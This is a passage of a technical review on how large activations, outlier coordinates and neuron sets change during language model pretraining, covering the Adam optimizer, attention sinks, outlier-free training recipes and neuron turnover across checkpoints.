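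4. The largest entry's share is 2.51 / (2.51 + 0.20), or about 92 percent.

In a 2,000-token text, the other entries add up to about 4.1 million σ² and the share falls to 38 percent. The same calculation for two other Pythia models gives:

| Model | Top-to-median ratio | Coordinates | Share in 100 tokens | Share in 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 83 | 128 | 20% | 1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,350 | 2,048 | 92% | 38% |
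| Pythia-12B | 3,200 | 5,120 | 90% | 31% |

These are shares of the squared activation in the final model. The large entry was absent at initialization, so they also approximate its share of the squared change since then, if the other entries started small. If the other entries started as large as they ended, and their starting values were unrelated to their final ones, their squared change would double, and the shares for Pythia-1.4B would be 86 and 23 percent. The estimate also assumes a single massive activation. The large coordinate's share is higher if it is also massive at a second token, as in LLaMA2-7B.

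The assumption that the other entries are normally distributed is the most likely to fail. Sun and colleagues list the largest entries and several percentiles for LLaMA2-7B on a short sentence. The squares of the entries outside the top four add up to at least 13 times what a normal distribution with the same median would give. If the same were true of Pythia-1.4B, the share in a 100-token text would drop from 92 percent to just under half.

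For LLaMA2-7B itself, the same list supports a firmer estimate that doesn't rely on the normal distribution. Even if every unlisted entry is as large as the ranking permits, the four massive activations account for at least 96 percent of the total squared activation. All four are in two of the 4,096 coordinates. The share would be lower in a longer text, because the input sentence is only about ten tokens long.

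Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied longer texts and found that in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the first token's vector accounts for nearly all of the total squared length of the tokens' vectors, averaged over 100 texts. The pattern looked much the same on mathematics problems, code and ordinary prose. This supports the claim that one token dominates the total, but it doesn't show how many coordinates of that token's vector are large.

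The change since initialization seems highly concentrated if all tokens are pooled. In models that have massive activations only at the first token, leaving out that token would remove most or all of the concentration.

A few entries can account for most of the change since initialization but very little of the change between neighboring checkpoints late in training. Suppose the ratio of the largest entry to the median in Pythia-1.4B rises by 1,000 with each tenfold increase in training steps, while the median stays fixed. Between steps 100,000 and 101,000, the largest entry then grows by 4.3 medians, or 2.9σ, so its squared change is about 8.5σ². If every other entry in a 100-token text changes by a tenth of σ, their combined squared change is about 2,048σ² and the largest entry's share is 0.4 percent. If they change by a hundredth of σ, its share is 29 percent. The actual share depends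 on how much ordinary entries change in 1,000 steps, which someone could measure directly from the Pythia checkpoints.

### How widespread the pattern is

Most of these results come from models released before 2025. The survey by Chen and colleagues covers newer models. Its main comparison includes 24 checkpoints from eight open families, all run on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty of the 24 have massive activations under a version of the original definition that compares each entry with the median of its own token's vector. In 22 of the 24, the largest activation overall is in the residual stream rather than inside an attention or MLP block.

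The largest activation is 696,320 in Google's Gemma-3-27B but only 132 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Within a family, larger models usually have larger maxima, but the family matters more than the size. In Alibaba's series, the maxima rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP weights, had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than conventional models of similar total size, although the survey included only two such pairs.

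Three of the four checkpoints that fail the definition are Qwen3.5 models, whose activations are small overall. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fails because its largest activation, 7,968, is only about 570 times the median of 13.9 in the same token's vector. With a median that high, the rest of the vector also contributes a good deal to the total, so the size of the largest activation is not enough to determine its share.

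The survey also compared three Qwen2.5 models before and after instruction tuning. The maximum stayed at 7,968 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and rose from 13,248 to 13,312 in the 7-billion one. The published figures match the spacing of bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values near 13,000 are 64 apart, so the increase is a single rounding step. In the 32-billion model the maximum fell from 30,848 to 22,144. The survey traces the effect of tuning mainly to late layers. Coordinates that account for much of the change in pretraining may therefore barely move in fine-tuning, although rounding could hide a change of a few dozen, which is large compared with the movement of an ordinary coordinate.

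### Coordinates that are large at most tokens

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Outlier coordinates are unusually large, or vary unusually much, across most tokens, and they are usually not the coordinates with massive activations. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them had massive activations. Outlier coordinates are less extreme, but they are better evidence about ordinary tokens.

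Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied these large coordinates in the last layer of eight models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical absolute value over 50,000 text fragments was in the top 1 percent of all values in the layer. They measured each value at the end of a fragment of about 100 words, so the measurements exclude the first token. Pythia-12B has 36 outlier coordinates out of 5,120. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, whereas zeroing 36 random coordinates made almost no difference. The outlier coordinates mostly raise the probability of very common words such as "the".

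On average, the 36 coordinates are 9.8 standard deviations above the layer's mean absolute activation. If the other 5,084 are roughly normally distributed, the 36 account for about half of the squared activation or more. The final normalization step rescales each coordinate and makes these 36 larger, so the raw residual stream may be less concentrated. Even so, this estimate suggests that the concentration is not limited to the first token.

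The set of outlier coordinates changes much more during training than across texts. Pythia-12B had one outlier coordinate at step 500 and 38 at step 4,000, but only 11 of those 38 were still outliers at the end. Anyone who chose coordinates to monitor at step 4,000 would therefore have missed 25 of the final 36. At step 64,000 the model had 21 outliers, including 18 of the final 36, and the other 18 qualified only later. The set may be more stable in BERT. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports the same two outlier coordinates at all the checkpoints of one BERT training run.

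Outlier coordinates can also persist through fine-tuning. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They used four random seeds and defined an outlier coordinate as one with at least five times the average variance. In GPT-2, the three largest outlier coordinates from pretraining were still the three largest after fine-tuning, though their variance increased and their average values fell. Persistence was weaker in Pythia, where no coordinate in the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models was an outlier in more than 70 percent of the runs.

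They then tested whether one coordinate was enough to do the task. They took the outlier coordinate with the highest variance in the fine-tuned model, chose a threshold using training examples, and predicted one label for values above it and the other for values below. With GPT-2 on film reviews, this rule was right 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for the whole model. With Pythia-410M, the rule and the whole model both scored 91.4 percent at judging whether a sentence answers a question.

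The result does not hold for every model or task. On the same question-answering test, the rule scored 70 percent with BERT, against 90 percent for the full model. Even with Pythia-410M, on a smaller test of whether one sentence follows from another, the rule scored 48 percent, slightly worse than guessing, against 72 percent for the full model. The highest-variance coordinate is also not always the most informative. In a case where BERT's largest outlier coordinate had failed, its fifth-largest came within 1 percent of the full model's score.

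In some models, then, fine-tuning stores the answer to a task in a coordinate that was already an outlier. But Rudman and colleagues only read the answer from that coordinate and did not remove the coordinate from the fine-tuned models. Other coordinates may hold the same answer, so the model might still be able to do the task without the one they chose.

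## Why the growth lands on particular coordinates

A transformer's equations give no coordinate of the residual stream a special role. If a large, nearly constant vector helps the model, it should help just as much when it is spread over all 2,048 coordinates as when it is concentrated in two. An explanation therefore has to cover both why training produces such a vector and why the vector is concentrated in a few coordinates.

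### The optimizer

The best-supported explanation for the alignment is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. A weight's gradient measures how quickly the model's error changes as that weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Leaving out small corrections, the update is

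w ← w − η · m / √v

where η is the learning rate. A weight with tiny gradients therefore moves about as far as one with huge gradients, provided that its gradients keep the same sign.

Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.1. SGD moves the first 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves each by the learning rate, η. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient has components of about 7.1 and 7.0. Adam would move equally along both, which would move the first original weight by 1.4η and leave the second unchanged. SGD takes the same step with either set of axes. Each weight in a block's output matrix writes to exactly one coordinate of the residual stream, so Adam's scaling singles out the stream's own axes.

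Elhage and colleagues arrived at Adam as the explanation by ruling out alternatives in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates. They measured alignment with the coordinates by kurtosis, which for entries that average zero is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of 3, and a few dominant entries push it higher. Dividing the total number of coordinates by the kurtosis gives the effective number of coordinates.

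The researchers first suspected layer normalization, the step that rescales a token's vector before each block, because it has a separate learned scale for every coordinate. A model with one shared scale trained equally well but still had the outliers. To test for rounding errors, they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3, the value for a normal distribution, but activations measured along the axes of the layers' weights still had heavy tails. When each layer used a different rotation, the tails nearly vanished. The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights and depend on many layers sharing them. The strongest remaining candidate for the cause was the Adam optimizer, whose updates depend on those axes, but the researchers did not consider this proven.

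Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same 12-million-parameter model on synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD reached the same loss but needed about 16 times as many steps. Only the optimizer differed, so this is clean evidence that the optimizer caused the difference in kurtosis, although the model is tiny. The experiment doesn't show whether SGD concentrates change in a few directions that don't line up with any axis.

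### Attention sinks

The usual explanation for why the first token's vector becomes so large starts with attention, since Adam does not account for it. A head's weights over the available positions must add up to 1, so when no earlier token is relevant, the weight still has to go somewhere, usually to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* finds that in popular models such as Llama, 98 percent of heads attend most strongly to the first token.

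Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations support these sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, the process has five steps:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. This turns its vector toward a particular direction, s.
2. The MLP block in layer 2 amplifies that direction. Its output at a massive coordinate is roughly λ(s · h)², where h is the normalized vector and λ is a large constant. The massive coordinates share nearly the same s, so they grow together.
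3. Later blocks normalize the vector before reading it. A few entries make up nearly all of its length, so normalization shrinks the others to almost nothing and leaves nearly the same vector for every text.
4. Attention heads can learn to direct unused attention to this fixed vector.
5. A block near the end of the network adds values of the opposite sign, which cancels the massive activations.

In each of the seven models they tested, at least 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position.

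Another explanation is that a large vector keeps gradients small during training. A token that all later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them, and normalization divides those gradients by the size of the token's vector. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this in a 51-million-parameter model by zeroing the large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the vector's overall size stayed nearly constant, whichever coordinate they zeroed. This gives a reason for the vector to be large, but not for its size to be concentrated in a few coordinates.

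### Frequent tokens and coordinate 275

Outlier coordinates seem to serve a different purpose, which is to boost common words, as described earlier. Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier coordinates in the last layer of Pythia-12B and set the other 5,084 to zero. The model then predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 text fragments and was right 4.7 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent when they kept 36 random coordinates instead. The boost hardly depends on context. When the full model predicts "States", the outlier coordinates add about as much to the score of "the" as when it predicts "the", but the other coordinates outweigh them.

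Three of the eight models did not fit this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier coordinates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In Stable-12B, the outliers mattered for accuracy but did not clearly favor any common word. Timing is also evidence against the idea that favoring common words requires outliers, because Pythia-12B already overpredicted common words at step 500, when it had only one outlier coordinate. The tendency apparently develops first and becomes concentrated in a few coordinates later in training.

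One GPT-2-scale training run shows how a single coordinate can take on this role. The model had 768 coordinates and no separate term for word frequency in its output layer, so it had to represent frequency in the residual stream. By chance, the embedding of "the" started with a value of −3.7 at coordinate 275, the most extreme of its entries. The token makes up 3.4 percent of the training text, enough to pull the coordinate's average to −0.22, one of the most lopsided in the model. A feedback loop followed:

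- At step 1, only the output layer learned, because every block's output started at zero. Tokens that often follow "the" received a lower output weight at coordinate 275, and most others received a higher one. About 9,000 of the 50,000 tokens went down, mostly common ones.
- At step 2, a negative value at coordinate 275 therefore made common tokens more likely, so the MLP neurons began to push the coordinate down. It became more negative in 98 percent of activations.
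- Later steps repeated the cycle.

By step 600, coordinate 275 had the largest average value in the stream just before the output layer. A vector pointing only in its negative direction produced predictions that roughly matched each token's overall frequency. Coordinates 573 and 360 had similar roles, with 360 favoring words that start a document. This is a single run and doesn't isolate the optimizer's effect, but it shows how chance differences at initialization can determine which coordinate grows.

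### Chance decides the coordinate

McClendon and colleagues found that the coordinates carrying massive activations also depend on chance. Three Pythia-410M runs with different random seeds had no top-three coordinate in common. In the standard run, the eventual top three ranked highest by about step 4,000 and stayed there until step 143,000. The top three were also the same across ten unrelated passages.

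The three coordinates, out of the model's 1,024, made up 55 percent of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99 percent at the end of training. They started small, so they probably account for most of this token's change since initialization.

Adam also seems to keep these coordinates large. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. McClendon and colleagues measured how strongly the gradients counteract this decay in the weights that write to the large coordinates. The raw effect was about 0.0001, far below Pythia's decay rate of 0.01. But Adam divides gradients by a running average of their size, which amplifies small, steady gradients, and this raised the effect above the decay rate. For random coordinates, it stayed near zero. The measurements did not predict which large coordinates would survive and which would later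 collapse, and this remains unexplained.

Weight decay limits the growth. In the 51-million-parameter model, the peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay rate, so quadrupling the decay rate would roughly halve the peak.

### Models trained without outliers

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a training recipe meant to prevent outliers, because they make it harder to store a model's numbers in few bits. The recipe replaces Adam with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. The gradient matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ holds the strength of each direction, and Muon uses approximately UVᵀ as the update. This gives every direction the same strength, and rotating the axes only rotates the update.

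The recipe also gives normalization a single scale and adds a learned matrix that spreads the embeddings' outliers across coordinates. Park and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with different parts of it:

| Optimizer | Other changes | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | None | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | None | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
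| Muon throughout | None | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Embedding matrix | 703.23 | 12.3 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Single-scale normalization | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | Both | 0.04 | 11.2 |

The full recipe removed the outliers without increasing perplexity, and its average score on ten benchmarks was 41.4, compared with 41.5 for Adam. A longer run on 1 trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers.

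*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that Muon's effect must be separated from that of the architectural changes. The table partly separates them. Excess kurtosis was still 361 when Adam wasn't used at all, so Adam can't be the only cause at this scale. The separate scales in normalization are probably another cause. Elhage and colleagues had found that removing those scales does not help under Adam, so either cause may be enough to produce outliers on its own.

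The outlier-free model lost its massive activations but still had attention sinks. By contrast, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) credits changes to the training recipe with eliminating both.

Gated attention shrinks massive activations while keeping Adam's scaling. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. A head with nothing useful to add can then output almost nothing without a sink. They trained 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models on 400 billion tokens with AdamW, a common version of Adam. With gating, the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761. The gates added 201 million parameters,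 but using the same number for extra attention heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a broader comparison with 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are across heads:

| Change to the standard model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
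| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Training loss only from position 1,024 onward | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Gated attention | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

Massive activations and sinks can each occur without the other. Training only on later positions made the largest activation ten times larger but eliminated most of the sinks, and the bounded function had the opposite effect. Sinks may still be the reason massive activations develop in a standard model.

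These changes show that a capable model doesn't need extreme growth in a few coordinates, so measurements of concentration in Pythia or LLaMA2 may not apply to models with gated attention or a different optimizer. A model may still need the function that the large coordinates serve, with a gate or another kind of sink performing it instead. The studies of gating and normalization report only the largest activation, so milder outlier coordinates could remain in those models.

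### Outlier weights

The weights also develop outliers, but much milder ones. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) tracks Pythia models of 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The weights start out normally distributed. MLP weights develop heavy tails within the first few thousand steps, and the attention weights that compute queries, keys and values do so by about step 20,000. The attention output weights stay close to normal. Gradients also have mild tails, which suggests that activation outliers build up over many updates rather than from a few enormous ones.

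Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, found that the overall size of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's weights fell during pretraining, while the largest weights moved further from the median. Activations followed a similar pattern, most clearly in the early layers. Merrill conjectured that the outlier weights have an outsized role in the model's computation, but did not test this by removing them.

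Mild weights can produce extreme activations in more than one way. In the GPT-2-scale run, the 33,792 MLP neurons lowered coordinate 275 only slightly on average at step 2, but about half of them were active on any given token, so thousands of small effects added up. In LLaMA2-7B, certain neurons in the layer 2 MLP block have unusually large output weights at the massive coordinates, and the block's quadratic response amplifies their effect further, so a few neurons may account for much of the growth of the model's massive activations.

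## Which neurons carry a function keeps changing during pretraining

The coordinates that carried massive activations in Pythia-410M ranked highest from about step 4,000 until the end of training. MLP neurons are less stable. The most detailed evidence comes from Wilam's study of the neurons that respond to Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B. Wilam looked for an equivalent of what neuroscientists call "representational drift," in which the neurons that respond to something reorganize over days or weeks while the animal's behavior stays the same. Wilam recorded the opposite hypothesis in advance, that most constructs' neurons would stop changing at some point in the two trillion tokens of training, but this happened for none of the 169 constructs.

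### From prompts to a set of neurons

To find the neurons for a construct such as the "for" loop, Wilam used four steps:

1. Generate 720 prompts that contain a "for" loop and 720 that contain the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment or as part of a variable name. The surrounding code varies at rates taken from 253,398 public Python files.
2. Record each neuron's activation at the word "for", and restate it in units of that neuron's usual spread at similar positions in ordinary code.
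3. Subtract the neuron's average over the second group of prompts from its average over the first. The difference is its response to the loop, without its response to the word.
4. Rank all 147,456 neurons by this difference and keep the top 5 percent, or 7,373 neurons. These are the construct's carriers.

Wilam repeated steps 2 to 4 at all 35 pretraining checkpoints with the same prompts. To measure how much the carrier sets depend on the choice of prompts, Wilam also ran a second batch drawn in the same way. At a trained checkpoint, the two batches' carrier sets typically shared 84 percent of their neurons, compared with 28 percent in an untrained model and 5 percent for random sets. Turnover between two checkpoints is the share of the earlier carrier set that is missing from the later one. Wilam subtracted 16 percentage points from this figure because the two batches' sets typically differed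 by that much at the same checkpoint.

The units in step 2 affect which neurons are selected as carriers. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tried coarser definitions of a "similar position" and got carrier sets that shared a median of 73 to 87 percent of their neurons with the original sets. Turnover was less sensitive to the definition, changing by half a percentage point or less with one of the coarser ones.

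Carrier sets are large, and the carriers of the "for" loop are in all 24 layers. Responses are concentrated, but in thousands of neurons. At the first checkpoint, the 5 percent of neurons with the largest responses accounted for at least half of the total squared response for 167 of the 169 constructs. That share would be about 28 percent if responses were normally distributed.

### Performance levels off while the neurons change

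Wilam tracked 24 series of losses for the 16 constructs whose grammar largely determines a next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". The loss, in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. From 84 billion tokens, 4 percent of the way through training, to the end of pretraining, the loss stayed flat in 20 series and rose in the other 4.

Meanwhile, the model seems to have become more dependent on the carriers. Wilam set the current carriers' activations to zero and compared the rise in loss with that from zeroing random sets of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.14), 0.25 at 84 billion (0.03 to 0.66) and 0.40 at the end of training (0.10 to 0.70). A rise of 0.40 nats divides the probability of the correct token by about 1.5. The intervals are wide, and the effect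 varies greatly between constructs. For "try", zeroing the carriers at the end of training raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than zeroing a random set.

Only 14 percent of the neurons that carried the function at 84 billion tokens still carried it at the end of training. Zeroing the old set at that point raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than zeroing a random set, with an interval (−0.01 to 0.42) that includes zero.

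The turnover did slow down. These are the median shares of a carrier set that left between two checkpoints, after subtracting the noise floor:

| Steps between checkpoints | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% (from 4.19 billion tokens) | 19% (just before 84 billion) |
| 20,000–30,000 | 40% (from 84 billion) | 30% (near the end) |
| 50,000–100,000 | 53% (from 84 billion) | 35% (near the end) |

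The 5 percent cutoff does not explain this pattern. Wilam tried six cutoffs, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and no construct's set became stable at any of them.

Many neurons that leave a set come back. Of 18 million departures between neighboring checkpoints, 57 percent ended in a return to the same set, after a median absence of 10,000 steps. The figure was 17 percent for comparison neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The departed neurons' closeness to the cutoff may explain part of this difference, since a third of them were still in the top 10 percent and the comparison neurons were matched only on being outside the set. But random noise near the cutoff is not the main explanation, because in 92.5 percent of departures the neuron dropped by more than the difference between the two batches of prompts.

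Individual neurons return to the set that carries a construct, but the whole set does not recur. For 167 of the 169 constructs, the set at every checkpoint was most similar to one at a neighboring checkpoint, so the model was not switching between a few fixed sets. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can carry a construct, with different neurons from the pool carrying it as training continues.

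### How the gap between checkpoints can mislead

Wilam found four measurement errors during the analysis, and the most instructive one came from uneven gaps between checkpoints. The original rule compared each checkpoint with a later one that had between 1.25 and 2 times as many tokens. It counted a construct as settled once at least 70 percent of its carriers remained at the later checkpoint and the figure stayed above that level. The size of the gap could change the result. At a single checkpoint, one construct kept 61 percent of its carriers when the later checkpoint had 1.56 times as many tokens, but 72 percent when it had 1.25 times as many. Near the end of training, only the closest checkpoint was within the allowed range, so twelve constructs appeared to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens.

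Uneven gaps between checkpoints can also make turnover appear to speed up when it is slowing. Between neighboring checkpoints, the share of carriers that stayed fell from 66 percent at around 70 billion tokens to 49 percent after 1.5 trillion, but the gap also grew from 1,000 steps to about 90,000. Dividing turnover by the number of steps doesn't fix this, because turnover doesn't grow in proportion to the gap. One reason is that some neurons drop out and later return. In an early draft, that calculation made turnover look roughly constant. Only the comparison at fixed gaps showed it slowing.

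The other two errors also produced false results. In the final stretch of training, when the learning rate was falling, all 169 constructs appeared to settle at the first checkpoint because the stretch was so short that every pair of checkpoints was close together. Wilam also initially measured each construct's response in units of the neurons' usual spread. By that measure, the response grew for 144 constructs, but the raw response shrank for 148. The spread had shrunk during training, which made the responses look larger.

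Wilam corrected the settling rule after seeing the data, so the new rule was tested on the real series with artificial settling added. It detected 99 percent of abrupt cases between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and nearly all gradual ones up to 500 billion. It missed every gradual case at 1 trillion tokens or later, so some constructs could have been settling slowly toward the end of training without being detected.

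The study covers one training run of one model, and its prompts are synthetic Python, whereas the model was trained on 607 programming languages. Performance may also not have been final, since 7 of 23 loss series ended the last stretch below their pretraining level. However, the training data and the learning rate changed at the same time.

### Why the neurons might keep moving

One theory, derived for a two-layer network, is that noise in gradient updates keeps pushing weights in directions that don't affect the loss. The theory predicts slower change for common inputs, but Wilam found no relation between a construct's frequency and how fast the neurons carrying it changed.

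The weights of layer 12, the only layer Wilam examined, move partly like noise. Adam changes a weight by about the learning rate η at each step, so D independent steps would move it by about η√D. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65 percent of that distance early in training and 30 percent late in training. The steps increasingly cancel each other out, as if the weights were wandering within a shrinking region.

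Wilam favors the explanation that many sets of neurons can implement the same function, and training moves among them. That fits the stable loss and the returning neurons, but nothing in this run explains why the region shrinks. Training the same model twice, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, would help separate the possible causes.

### Results that seem to disagree

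Other studies report neurons that persist through training, but they follow different kinds of neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared five separately trained GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. It called a neuron universal if its activations over 5 million tokens closely matched those of a neuron in another model. Its highest correlation with any neuron in that model had to exceed its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's neurons by more than 0.5. About 5 percent of neurons qualified, and over 80 percent of those still qualified at later checkpoints (over 90 percent in the last two layers).

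Universal neurons are the ones that separate training runs converge on, so one would expect them to be unusually stable. The result doesn't cover the other 95 percent of neurons. A universal neuron can also keep the same general activation pattern but slip from the top 4 percent to the top 6 percent of responders to "for" loops, and so leave the carrier set for that construct.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found even faster turnover than Wilam did in one model and much more stability in another. They tested OLMo-7B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the same developer, on 906 facts and associations, such as which country Paris is in. They measured a neuron's importance by how much adding its output to the residual stream raised the log-probability of the right answer. In OLMo-7B, the overlap (Jaccard index) between the top 1 percent of neurons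 at successive checkpoints peaked at 10.2 percent around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9 percent by step 600,000. In OLMoE, it reached 44.2 percent by step 1.2 million.

The decline in OLMo-7B may be partly due to longer gaps between checkpoints, since the later ones appear to be about 100,000 steps apart and the early ones much closer together. Longer gaps can't explain the rise in OLMoE. The two models were also trained on different data, so architecture may not be the only reason they differ.

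The set of top neurons in OLMo-7B kept changing, but those in it at any given time were important. Masking the current top 1 percent of neurons cut the model's score on the facts by 96 percent on average, compared with 35 percent in OLMoE.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller group of neurons. They looked at subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", using Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M. For each checkpoint, they ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to choosing the right verb form, then found the smallest top-ranked group at the subject noun that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb form, and swapping in activations from the sentence with the opposite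 grammatical number had to shift that preference at least halfway.

Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000, when this group had 555 neurons. The group shrank to 83 at step 5,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 41 at step 50,000 and ended at 31. Of the final 31 neurons, 29 had been in the group at step 50,000, but at least 524 of the original 555 were no longer in it. Measured turnover can therefore be high or low, depending on whether one starts from the original group or the final one.

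The neurons that stayed also changed their connections. Early in training, agreement in Pythia-1B relied mainly on two attention heads in layer 15, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and the neurons increasingly worked through it. Two of the ten Pythia-410M runs also lost nearly all their agreement neurons after spikes in training loss. In one of them, none of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 were in the final group.

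The results are easier to compare as the share of an earlier group that is still there later. For the fact neurons, this means converting the Jaccard index to an overlap:

| Neurons followed | Share of the model's neurons | Interval | Share still in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers of Python constructs, OpenCoder-1.5B | 5% | 84 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens | 14% |
| Most important for facts, OLMo-7B | 1% | Successive checkpoints | 19% at the peak, 9% at the end |
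| Most important for facts, OLMoE | 1% | Successive checkpoints | 61% at the end |
| Universal neurons, GPT-2 Small | About 5% | 100,000 or 200,000 steps | Over 80% |
| Agreement neurons, Pythia-1B | 0.03% | Steps 50,000 to 143,000 | 71% |

The intervals and selection methods differ too much to rank the models. Still, the table suggests that a small core of neurons can keep carrying a simple grammatical rule, while a broad set of responsive neurons keeps changing.

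Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, provide independent evidence that neuron rankings change more between checkpoints that are further apart. They studied OLMoE and OpenMoE, two models whose MLP layers are divided into separate blocks called experts. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the residual stream, which combines its activation, its output vector and the weight the model gives to its expert. The median rank correlation between neighboring pretraining checkpoints was 0.94 in OLMoE and 0.84 in OpenMoE. Between the first and last checkpoints, it was 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

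Units larger than individual neurons are more stable. When Zhou and colleagues added up the scores within each expert, the correlation between neighboring checkpoints rose to 0.99 and 0.92. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) suggests that in OLMo-7B, whole MLP blocks keep their roles better than attention heads do. A block can keep its role while the most important neurons inside it change, so this finding is compatible with the neuron turnover Wang and colleagues found in the same model. Features tracked across checkpoints also appear to consolidate.

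### Token embeddings also move late in training

Changes in the token embeddings are part of the change vector too. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) examined 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. It compared the distances between words' embeddings with human ratings of similarity and with grammatical categories such as parts of speech. In Pythia-12B, most of this correspondence had formed by about 15 percent of training, but the embeddings kept changing substantially afterward.

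Frequent words settled earlier in training, although each occurrence changed them less. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of their random starting positions. Frequency probably matters more here than for Wilam's carriers because a token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token appears in the training batch, while many kinds of text update an MLP neuron's weights.

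The word pairs whose distance fell most after step 20,000 were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. The largest fall was 0.476. Papadimitriou and Prince used Spearman distance, which depends only on the rank order of each vector's entries. In a vector with 5,120 entries, changing one entry changes this distance by at most about 6/5,120, or 0.0012. A fall of 0.476 therefore requires changes to at least 400 entries across the two vectors, and so to at least 200 coordinates. The change wasn't confined to a few coordinates, but a few could still account for most of the squared change, because ranks don't measure how much each entry changed.

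### What turnover implies for the top-k share

Turnover depends on which neurons cross a cutoff, while the top-k share depends on how far neurons move. Suppose ten neurons far above the cutoff each rise by 10 units, while 2,000 neurons near the cutoff move by 0.1, enough to carry many of them across it. Turnover is high, but the first ten neurons account for 98 percent of the squared change. If every neuron's response doubled instead, turnover would be zero, but the change would be distributed across neurons in the same proportions as their responses.

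Turnover does put a lower bound on how many neurons changed. Because the carrier set has a fixed size, ten neurons that enter it can displace only ten others. Late in training, turnover beyond the noise floor was about 30 percent of Wilam's carriers over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. That is about 2,200 neurons for a typical construct, far more than changes in a few dozen neurons could produce.

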